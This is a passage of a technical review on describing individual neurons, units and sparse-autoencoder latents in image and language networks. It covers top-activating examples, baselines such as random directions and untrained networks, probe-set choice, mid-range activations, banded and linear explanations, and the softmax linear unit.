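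Outliers also contribute to the problem. In the Quora corpus, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of sentences took up 48% of all top-ten places. A few odd sentences could therefore lead to the same description for several neurons. But the problem remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences, so outliers can't be the whole explanation.

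They distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences with that concept become more common, whatever the starting point.
- A *dataset-level concept* has a direction like this only within the region of one corpus.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

Calling neuron 221 a detector of song titles implies that it represents a global concept, but the top examples from a single corpus would be consistent with any of the three kinds of concept.

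To look for global concepts, the researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. The trend appeared in 23% to 30% of pairs within a single corpus, and in 1.9% of pairs across all four corpora. Four independent trends would coincide by chance in fewer than one pair in a million, so BERT's neurons have some meaning that holds across corpora. Much of it concerns very common words like "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a list of ten sentences.

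### The same units with different photographs

The probe set can also change what a unit in an image network appears to detect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to 123 units of a scene classifier, using two collections of labeled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. The resulting labels were very different for 60 of the units. For example, one unit's label changed from "pool table" with ADE20K to "horse" with Pascal, and another's changed from "washer" to "bicycle".

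When the researchers checked a unit's label from one collection against the other, it usually scored below 0.04, Network Dissection's cut-off for a detector. This suggests that the labels don't differ simply because the units are polysemantic, since both labels would then fit. The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the collections' content does. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Differences between the collections' vocabularies may also contribute.

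### Random directions in image networks

In BERT, the top examples for random directions shared a pattern about as often as those for neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same for image networks in 2013, but they only printed a few rows of top images for units and for random directions. The BERT study counted how often patterns appeared and used annotators who didn't know which sets of examples came from random directions.

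Bau and colleagues provide the main evidence against this view. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and applied a random rotation to the layer's activation space, which turned each unit into a mixture of all the original ones. The next layer could reverse the rotation, so a network with the rotated layer could classify images exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts that had a matching unit fell by 80%, and it fell by less when the rotation was smaller.

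The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards. Szegedy and colleagues looked for something the top images had in common, while Bau and colleagues used a much harder test, requiring a unit's strongest responses to outline one labeled concept across a whole collection. If a direction mixes a unit for dogs with a unit for grass, its top images may all show dogs on grass. These images would look coherent, but the direction's responses would not outline either the dogs or the grass very well.

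The advantage of single units also depends on the layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the same rotation test on layers that have no activation function. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units in either of the two networks tested, and in one, ConvNeXt, it increased the number. This agrees with the argument of Elhage and colleagues that a neuron is special only if the architecture makes it so. It may also help explain the BERT result, because no activation function acts separately on the 768 numbers in BERT's final output.

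### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a stricter baseline than a random direction in a trained network, because the random direction still draws on what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia language models with versions that had random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent from examples that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in other examples were the ones that activated the latent.

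The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, but the random networks did worse in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and of networks trained on chess games, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. Trained and random networks therefore don't always score similarly, but a researcher can't rule out a similarity without testing a random network.

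A random network can do this well because it still receives ordinary text and turns the same word into the same numbers every time. For example, a latent can respond only to the word "door", and its top examples will all contain "door". In a control, the researchers removed this consistency by giving a trained network new random numbers for every occurrence of every word, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

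The descriptions of latents in a random network may therefore be accurate, but they reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over different words. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers respond to more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't increase. The scores didn't reflect this difference because a description like "the word door" is at least as easy to verify as a description of an abstract idea.

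Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines which inputs activate each latent, and its decoder uses the active latents to rebuild the original activations. A language model described 200 latents, using up to 15 top-activating passages for each, and a second one predicted from each description whether other passages would activate the latent. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were 90% accurate for a normal autoencoder and 88% for one whose decoder had to stay close to its random starting values.

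The result with the constrained decoder is weak evidence about top examples because the encoder was free to learn, so training still determined which passages activated a latent. The constraint was also loose. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting direction. The version with a random encoder is the more relevant comparison, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Researchers who choose which latents to show could still find plenty of convincing examples for a paper among that 30%.

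There is less evidence of this kind for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on four layers of a CLIP image network by looking at images from several levels of each latent's activation. Some trained latents were clearer in two of the layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. This comparison is only an impression, because they didn't score the images. Bau and colleagues provide firmer evidence that training matters in image networks. In their scene classifier, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training data.

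### How much a coherent list proves

A coherent top list is weaker evidence that a unit is a dedicated detector when other units often produce one too. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a unit has a 50% chance of being a detector, and 95% of detectors have coherent top lists. If only 14% of other units had them, which is the rate for random sentences in the BERT study, a coherent list would raise the chance to 87%. If 82% of other units had them, which is the rate for random directions, it would raise the chance to only 54%.

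Random sentences are too easy a baseline. Random directions are a better test of whether a unit is more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of units, and an untrained network is a better test of whether training produced the pattern. A unit that does no better than these baselines may still have an accurate description, at least for inputs like those in the probe set, but the coherence of its top examples is not a good reason to think the unit has a special role. Deliberately altered models can also have misleading top examples.

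### Would a larger or more varied probe set help?

The corpora in the BERT study may have been too narrow. A larger and more varied probe set might solve the problem, though size and variety help in different ways.

A larger probe set reduces errors due to chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated by how much. One simple score for a description is its accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. With N inputs and C candidate concepts, the measured accuracy of every candidate is within the following distance of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

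error = √( log(2C / δ) / (2N) )

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 images, the error is at most 0.023 with 95% probability. Halving this bound takes four times as many images. Rare concepts can need far more. If the score is the AUROC (here, the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it), a concept that appears in one image in 1,000 needs about 10 million images for the same 0.023 bound.

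The formula assumes that the images are independent samples from a single source, and the guarantee only covers that source. Millions more Quora questions would make a researcher more certain that neuron 221 responds to song titles on Quora, but would not show how it responds to novels. Yan and colleagues also propose drawing 100 new probe sets at random from the original one and checking whether a unit keeps its label. In their examples, labels from Network Dissection were more stable than labels from CLIP-Dissect. This test has the same limitation because the new sets contain only images from the original, so a label can stay the same across all 100 sets and still fail on other data.

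A larger probe set can make the top list less representative. The top ten examples are the top 1% of 1,000 sentences but the top 0.001% of a million. If the researcher still looks only at the top ten, the extra data will mostly replace strong examples with more extreme ones.

Varied data is more useful than more data from the same source, because things that occur together in one source can occur separately in another. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray network that seems to respond to cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to a hospital's markings on its images. X-rays from other hospitals could reveal the mistake, while more from the same hospital might never do so.

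A varied probe set can also reveal a response that a narrow one would miss. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* that an image classifier seemed to use the same detector for the red stitching on baseballs and for the teeth and mouths of sharks. Someone who tested this detector only on photographs of sea life would have called it a shark detector. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a gray whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark.

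But merging several sources into one probe set may not help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of a neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus with those of its top ten in another. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other, so a merged top ten would come entirely from the first. The merged list might then look consistent because the conflicting examples ranked too low to appear. Separate lists for each source avoid this problem, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

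The choice of sources is less clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a probe set similar to the network's training data. Carter and colleagues used the training images because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize, and found that 100,000 sampled activations were often enough. Using training data or something similar is sensible, but it would not have prevented the confusion about neuron 221. BERT learned from Wikipedia and from novels, and the neuron's top sentences in the two had nothing in common. Training data can also lack things that the network will encounter in use. Until someone has tested a description on other data, it is safest to include the source in the wording, as in "questions about the meaning of songs, among questions on Quora".

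## Graded responses and what lies between the extremes

Even with a varied probe set, the top-activating examples may account for only a small part of what a unit does. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for feature A, 2 for feature B and 0 for everything else. In a probe set of 50,000 images, 50 contain A and 10,000 others contain B. The top 50 images all show A, but the activations add up to 500 for A and 20,000 for B, so B supplies 97.6% of the total. A researcher who looks only at the top images would call the unit an A detector and never see B.

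Summed activation may be the wrong measure of importance, because one activation of 10 could change the network's output more than five activations of 2 do. But B would still account for most of the unit's effect if that effect grew with the square of its activation (89%) or the cube (62%). At the fourth power, B's share would fall to 24%, less than A's.

### What a maximum reveals about other responses

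A researcher who knows something about the shape of a unit's response might be able to infer its intermediate activations from the two extremes. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) calculated when this is possible. They assumed that the researcher knows the highest and lowest possible activations and the inputs that produce them. They asked whether the researcher can then predict the activation for any other input, exactly or approximately, or at least tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

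Take a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1, and an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Two functions that fit are:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

The first function, f, stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. The second, g, rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, f is 0 and g is 1, so the safest guess is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range in both cases. A researcher who knew only the range could do equally well. Both functions are simple, since f is a single ReLU unit and g needs only one more step.

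Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little:

| What the researcher knows about the function | Do the extremes predict other responses? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | Only if the limit is tight |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No |
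| It is linear, with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The slope limit helps when it allows only one function. If the activation rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and the slope can't exceed 1, the function has to be a straight line. With a limit of 2, both f and g are possible again.

The failure for linear functions with several inputs looks odd, because a linear unit's favorite pattern is supposed to reveal its weights. The reason is that pixels have a limited range. Suppose two units each receive two pixels, p and q, that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

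first unit = 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1

second unit = 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9

Two linear units can both reach their maximum of 1 when pixel p is white and pixel q is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colors are reversed. But if both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The extremes show whether each pixel's weight is positive or negative but not how large it is, because every pixel is pushed to its limit. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a different constraint, such as the limit on overall intensity that Erhan and colleagues used, could make linear units predictable. It wouldn't make units in deeper layers predictable, because they are not linear functions of the image.

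These results concern the best possible input, which a researcher would try to synthesize. Geirhos and colleagues sketch an argument, but not a full proof, that the results extend to lists of real examples, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten inputs and still differ on inputs very close to those.

The theorems describe the worst case. Whenever a person correctly predicts a unit's responses, the same predictions could fail for another unit with the same extremes, but nobody knows how often training produces such units. People predicted activations well in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, where the test photographs came from the two ends of the activation range.

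Some preliminary evidence suggests that more linear units are easier to understand. For 84 units of an image classifier, Geirhos and colleagues started from a top photograph, changed it step by step to raise the activation further, and measured how sharply the direction of change turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the start tended to have responses that people had predicted better in an earlier study (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, which compared the whole path with a straight line, showed no such relation (0.02).

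### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

Whether the middle of the range matters in practice is something researchers can measure. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did so by ablation. They took ResNet-50, set one channel at a time to zero, and recorded how the network's classification of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images changed. They define the impact of a unit on one image as

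impact = (accuracy change − loss change) / 2

The accuracy change for an image is 1 if the network classifies it correctly only with the unit, −1 if it does so only without the unit, and 0 otherwise. This value is then divided by the number of images that the full network classifies correctly. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The loss change is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. A positive impact means that the unit helps.

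Suppose the full network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 50,000. If removing a unit makes the network misclassify one image and raises the loss on it by 0.5, the impact is (1/40,000 + 0.5/50,000) / 2, or 0.0000175. If removing it raises the loss on another image by 0.1 without changing the predicted label, the impact is 0.000001. Images whose predicted label changes therefore count for much more.

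Top Impact is the share of the total that comes from the images with the highest activations. If β is the fraction of images included, then

Top Impact(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top β of images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. The averages for ResNet-50, from its first convolution through its four main groups of layers, were:

| Images included | β | First convolution | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | All units |
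|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.0003 | 0.054% | 0.084% | 0.110% | 0.268% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.002 | 0.319% | 0.454% | 0.574% | 1.369% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 | 0.02 | 2.743% | 3.526% | 4.160% | 8.654% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 | 0.1 | 12.42% | 14.80% | 16.53% | 28.28% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 | 0.5 | 55.23% | 59.49% | 62.08% | 76.85% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

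The 15 images MILAN uses to describe a unit account for about 0.25% of the unit's effect, and the 100 images CLIP-Dissect uses to label one account for 1.5%. Even the 10% of images that activate a unit most account for less than a third of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that describing the highest activations is not enough to explain a unit.

The same numbers also support a more favorable view of top examples. The top 15 images are only 0.03% of the probe set, so each matters about 8.6 times as much as an average image, and more than 10 times as much in the last group of layers. A researcher who has time for only 15 images does much better with the top 15 than with a random selection, at least in later layers. In the first convolution, each top image matters only 1.8 times as much as an average one, so there is little reason to give it special attention.

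Top Impact could understate the importance of the top images for two reasons. It adds up absolute values, so thousands of tiny changes, some helpful and some harmful, can outweigh a few large ones even if they nearly cancel out. It also depends on how close the network was to changing its answer. If a unit's top images are clear, typical pictures that many other units also respond to, removing that unit may change very little, however strongly it responds to them. The measurements therefore show that a unit's effect is spread widely over the probe set, but not that each weak response has its own meaning.

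### A unit with a second role lower down

Unit 136 in ResNet-50's last group of layers, for example, has a middle range that does seem to have its own meaning. Oikarinen and Weng divided the unit's activations into eight equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and plotted which kinds of image fell into each. The images showed snow and skiing at high activations, and dogs and dog-like animals at lower ones. The existing methods they compared described only the snow. Another unit in the same group responded to birds across almost the whole range, but to different types of bird at different levels.

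The two roles of unit 136 may be less separate than they look. ImageNet includes several breeds of sled dog, which people often photograph in snow, so some of the dog pictures might activate the unit because of the snowy background. Testing the unit on pictures of the same breeds on grass would help settle this. The eight intervals also have equal width, and the upper ones contain far fewer images, so a handful of photographs can determine what the chart shows for those intervals.

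A mixture is more plausible for another unit in this group. CLIP-Dissect labeled it "lobster" and Network Dissection labeled it "hand", while the description from the whole range combined crustaceans with wind instruments. Hands appear in many pictures of people playing wind instruments, so the two older labels may each have captured one part of the response.

### Mid-range examples and learned biases

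Inputs that produce mid-range activations can also show which irrelevant cues a network has learned. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) tested this on output units in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. Unlike with hidden units, we know what output units are supposed to detect. An output unit's activation is its logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

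In one experiment, a small network was trained to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background. In the training images, squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. Position predicted the shape in about 60% of the images. The six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. From these images alone, a researcher would have concluded that the unit responds to squares and perhaps to size.

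They then picked six images at random from around the point where the logit changes from positive to negative. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Being on the left had raised the logit for the wrong shapes, and being in the wrong place had lowered it for some squares. At the top of the list, the shape and its size probably contribute so much that position hardly affects the order. Near zero, a small contribution from position can determine whether the logit is positive or negative.

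Six images alone are weak evidence, but a comparison of the network's internal representations also showed a faint grouping by position. On a test set where position and shape were unrelated, the network trained with this amount of bias was slightly more accurate than one trained without it, so its accuracy would not have revealed what it had learned.

O'Mahony and colleagues turned the idea into a method for repairing classifiers:

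1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. For each class, keep the images whose logit is close to zero.
3. Remove images whose labels look wrong, group the rest by their activations in the layer before the output, and look at each group to find out what its images share.
4. Use the groups to put together a balanced set of images, and retrain only the final layer on it.

The researchers applied the method to two standard tests. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of the training images show the birds against the expected background. The mid-range images for CelebA formed three groups. One showed hair between brown and blond, one had poor lighting or other oddities, and the third, which exposed the bias, showed blond people with short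 hair or other features that the network associated with men. When the researchers grouped all the images instead, they found no meaningful pattern.

The most telling measure is accuracy on the worst-served group, such as blond men:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
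| GEORGE, which groups all images | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Retraining on mid-range images | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |

Neither GEORGE nor the new method needs labels for the irrelevant attribute. The gains for the worst groups are large, although average accuracy on CelebA fell by 4.5 percentage points. Some of the success may be due to the people who inspected the groups. They increased the number of groups until a pattern emerged and could recognize a bias, whereas GEORGE forms its groups automatically.

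The result doesn't apply directly to hidden units. For an output unit, a logit near zero tends to mean that the network's classification of the image is uncertain. The middle of a hidden unit's range has no such interpretation, and with ReLU, an activation of zero usually means that the input contains nothing that excites the unit. O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden layers to future work.

### Describing five bands separately

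One remedy is to divide the activation range into bands and describe each one. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) does this with logical formulas, building on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020). The earlier paper replaced Network Dissection's single concepts with formulas such as "water OR river" or "street AND NOT car", but still described only the top 0.5% of activations.

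La Rosa and colleagues collect each unit's non-zero activations at every position in every image. They use the k-means algorithm to sort these into five clusters of similar values, and the lowest and highest values in each cluster become the limits of a band. For each band, they mark the positions where the activation falls within the limits. They then search for the formula of up to three concepts whose labeled regions overlap most with the marked area, measuring overlap by intersection over union, as Network Dissection does.

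The search starts with the best single concepts, extends each with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the best results and extends them again. Measuring the overlap for every candidate, almost 40,000 formulas, takes more than an hour for one unit and one band. La Rosa and colleagues first use the sizes and outlines of a formula's parts to calculate the highest overlap it could have, and skip the formula if that is too low. This leaves about 129 formulas to measure and cuts the time to less than two minutes.

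In the opening example, the method would put A and B in different bands and describe both. With real units, the lowest bands often have no useful description. Their formulas tend to be combinations like "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur for unit after unit. The researchers ran the method on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind in every band. They therefore treat them as default labels, which appear when a band has no particular meaning. Among 128 random units in each of two scene classifiers, the shares of bands with default labels were:

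| Network | Lowest band | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In the layer without ReLU, activations can be negative, and those near zero fall into the third band. Both ends of this layer's range have specific labels, which fits the earlier conclusion that a bottom list is worth reading when activations can fall well below a baseline. In the layer with ReLU, the labels for the upper three bands are nearly all specific, so describing only the top 0.5% would be incomplete.

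The contents of the bands vary from unit to unit. One unit responds to streets in every band, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises, while another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. La Rosa and colleagues also found that lower activations often surround the object that the highest ones pick out, and that the labels for lower activations are more general, such as "building" or "sky". The method could produce part of this pattern, because enlarging the coarse grid of activations to the size of the image creates a ring of intermediate values around every peak.

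They count about 85% of units as responding to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations, but they warn that these judgments are subjective. The increase is not evidence that lower bands are more mixed than the top one, because reading five labels per unit instead of one would produce about the same result. If each label independently had a 31% chance of being a mixture, about 84% of units would have at least one.

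To check that the network uses all the bands, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in each band and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking the lowest band changed 9.7% of predictions, masking each of the next three changed between 11.6% and 12.9%, and masking the highest changed 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. As with Top Impact, the weaker responses matter in total, but the strongest have the largest effect per activation. Activations in the lowest band still influence the output, even though they have no useful label.

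The main drawback is length. Five bands with three concepts each give up to 15 concepts per unit, and Oikarinen and Weng object that such an explanation is hard to understand. More bands would make it longer without adding much, since fewer than 30% of the labels were new with 10 or 15 bands.

### Describing a unit as a weighted sum

Linear explanations keep the whole range in one description. Instead of asking which concept a unit detects, Oikarinen and Weng look for a few concepts whose weighted sum predicts its activation:

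predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + ...

Each P is the probability that the image contains the concept. The opening example becomes 10 × A + 2 × B. For unit 136, the version based on class labels begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for a snowmobile, 0.1 for a ski and 0 for a sled, these three terms contribute 2.50 + 0.26 + 0, or 2.76.

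The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the probe set at random, with 70% of the images for fitting the weights, 10% for choosing the concepts and 20% for testing the result.
2. Estimate every P. Where the images have labels, use those. Otherwise, use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that judges each concept separately, so one image can score high for several.
3. Find weights that make the prediction as accurate as possible over all the fitting images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
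4. Take the ten concepts with the largest weights and keep the one that predicts the unit best. Add further concepts in the same way, refitting the weights each time.
5. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the best remaining one would raise the correlation between predicted and actual activations by less than 0.02.

The resulting descriptions are short, averaging between four and five concepts for units in the last group of layers in ResNet-50. On new images, their predictions follow the actual activations about twice as closely as those from single-label descriptions. The method takes about four seconds per unit once the probabilities have been computed.

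Because the method fits all the images, it can leave out a feature that is obvious in the top examples. In the opening example with perfect labels, B alone has a correlation of 0.93 with the activations and A alone only 0.35, so the search picks B first. Adding A then raises the correlation to 1, so the description includes both. But if only 10 images contained A instead of 50, B alone would reach 0.985. Adding A could then raise the correlation by only 0.015, which is below the limit, so the search would stop at "2 × B", although all of the top ten images show A. Reading the top examples alongside a linear explanation would reveal the omission.

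A weighted sum also has trouble with combinations. If a unit responds only to red balls, any weights that give the right prediction for red balls also predict some response to red cars, blue balls or both. A logical formula avoids this problem. Suppression is hard to capture because the search tries concepts in order of weight, starting with the largest positive one, so it normally leaves out concepts with negative weights. For the unit that responds to dogs but not to dogs in water, the search would find "dog" and miss "water". A formula with AND NOT can describe both.

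A formula treats all activations within a band as equal, while a weighted sum predicts a specific value, so the better choice depends on the unit. The linear method also predicts only each channel's mean, which probably contributes to its weaker results in layers before the last group.

### Recent work on several concepts per unit

Later methods also give a unit more than one description, but they don't always sample from further down the activation range. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for language models that takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a unit's activations. It sorts them into five groups by meaning, and a language model describes each group. In the opening example, the top 1% would be 500 images, 50 with A and 450 with B, so the method would find both features. If 500 images had contained A, it would have missed B.

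One GPT-2 XL neuron, which an earlier method had marked as possibly responding to a single thing, responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. To test the descriptions more generally, the researchers had a model write new texts for each one and measured how often these texts activated the unit more than ordinary texts did (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing). For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for a method that writes only one.

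Much of this difference comes from picking the best of five descriptions. The five descriptions averaged 0.65, and even the best of five taken from other neurons reached 0.65. The gap between 0.65 and 0.85 is good evidence that at least one description usually fits, but much weaker evidence that the unit has five roles, since the method always makes five groups.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) starts from the concept instead. For all training examples of a concept, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's activation, and assigns the concept the range

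from μ − τσ to μ + τσ

where τ sets how wide the range is. If sports texts give a unit a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and music texts give it a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then with τ = 2 sports gets the range from 4 to 8 and music the range from 1 to 3. A researcher could then change the unit's response to one of them and leave the other alone.

This works less well when the ranges overlap. It also gives the likely activation for a known concept, while someone reading a description usually wants the likely concept for a known activation. Even if nearly all sports texts fall between 4 and 8, most texts in that range could be about another topic that is much more common.

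Researchers still usually decide whether a unit has one role or several by looking at its top examples. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a single visual feature explains all of a unit's top-activating images, which are shown with heatmaps of where the unit responds. Unit 136 could easily pass this test because its top images all relate to snow.

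## Units that compete with one another

In most of the networks described so far, a unit's activation depends only on the unit's own weighted sums. In others, strong responses from other units in the layer also lower it. If we treat the pre-activation as evidence that the unit's feature is present, the activation in these networks measures that evidence relative to the evidence for other features. Sorting inputs by activation can therefore rank one with less evidence for the feature above one with more.

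### The softmax linear unit

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built this kind of competition into language models on purpose, hoping to make units easier to describe. GELU, the activation function they started from, multiplies a pre-activation by a factor that depends only on that pre-activation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the factor with one that depends on the whole layer:

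SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the pre-activations in the layer. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and divides each result by their total, which gives every unit a share between 0 and 1. The shares add up to 1, so one unit's share can grow only if other units' shares shrink.

A layer might have four units, where the first responds to dogs and the second to people. A photograph of a dog with its owner gives pre-activations of (4, 5, 0, 0). The dog unit's share is 54.6 / (54.6 + 148.4 + 1 + 1), or 0.27, so its activation is 4 × 0.27 = 1.07. A photograph of a less obvious dog on its own gives (3, 0, 0, 0). The dog unit's share is now 0.87 and its activation is 2.61, so this photograph ranks higher than the first even though it contains less evidence of a dog.

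When there is one strong rival with pre-activation r and the other units hardly matter, the dog unit's activation is roughly

activation ≈ x × sigmoid(x − r)

where x is the dog unit's own pre-activation. A pre-activation of 4 keeps 95% of its value against a rival at 1, half against a rival at 4, and less than 1% against a rival at 9. A high rank therefore means strong evidence without a stronger rival. An activation near zero can mean that there is no dog, or that there is an obvious dog next to something even more obvious.

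Competition between units can distort a description at both ends of the list. The dog unit's top photographs will mostly show dogs alone, so a captioning model might add "against a plain background", although the background matters only because it does not activate the other units. Dogs in crowded scenes could rank low enough for a method like concept induction to count them as examples of what the unit does not respond to.

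Elhage and colleagues chose SoLU because it penalizes superposition. If a feature has its own unit with a pre-activation of 4, that unit outputs 3.79. If the feature is spread over four units with a pre-activation of 1 each, every unit outputs only 0.25. This encourages features to get their own units during training.

### A blind test of 660 units

To test whether this worked, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, one with SoLU and one without. They drew 60 units at random from each model and 60 from a control model, 660 in all. Three of the researchers judged the units without knowing which model they came from. For each unit, they spent a minute or two on about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly, with the activating words highlighted. They marked the unit as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest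 activations.

| Models | Ordinary units | SoLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is too large to be due to chance, since it was measured on 240 units of each kind. The gain at 64 layers is about five units out of 60, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in the largest model may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a reader can't work out in two minutes. One judge accepted only about 20% of the ordinary units, while the other two accepted 40%, apparently because this judge was less willing to ignore weak activations.

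The judges saw only top examples, and SoLU changes which examples reach the top. It removes from the top passages in which many units respond at once, which may be the hardest to summarize in one rule. The units may have become more specific, or the competition may only have moved the confusing cases further down the list.

### What normalization restores

SoLU on its own made the models worse. They performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition is useful and SoLU prevents it. Elhage and colleagues found that they could recover the loss by adding a normalization step after SoLU. The step, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the layer's activations from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. (It also applies a learned gain and bias, which the numbers below leave out.)

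For the photograph of the dog alone, the activations are (2.61, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.13. The dog unit's normalized value is therefore (2.61 − 0.65) / 1.13 = 1.73. A much fainter dog produces pre-activations of (1, 0, 0, 0) and a dog unit activation of only 0.48, but the normalized value is still 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in overall size.

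| Photograph | Dog unit's pre-activation | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious dog with its owner | 4 | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| Less obvious dog, alone | 3 | 2.61 | 1.73 |
| Faint dog, alone | 1 | 0.48 | 1.73 |

The photographs rank in a different order in each column. The judges in the blind test saw passages sorted by the values after SoLU, but the rest of the network receives the values after normalization.

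The extra normalization step also restores spread-out features. If a feature gives two of the four units a pre-activation of 1, SoLU reduces each to 0.37, which would put the input far down both units' lists. Normalization raises both to 1.00. If a third unit also has a pre-activation of 5, the two units end up at −0.57, almost the same as a unit with a pre-activation of 0 (−0.58). The spread-out feature therefore reaches the rest of the network only when no unit responds strongly to its own feature. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models use small activations in this way, and that SoLU made some features easier to describe by hiding others.

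The researchers checked this informally on a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Some examples were ranked by the unit's value before normalization and others by its value afterward. Among weak responses, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization. The check covered only one unit, and the researcher knew which ranking each example came from, but the result matches the explanation's prediction.

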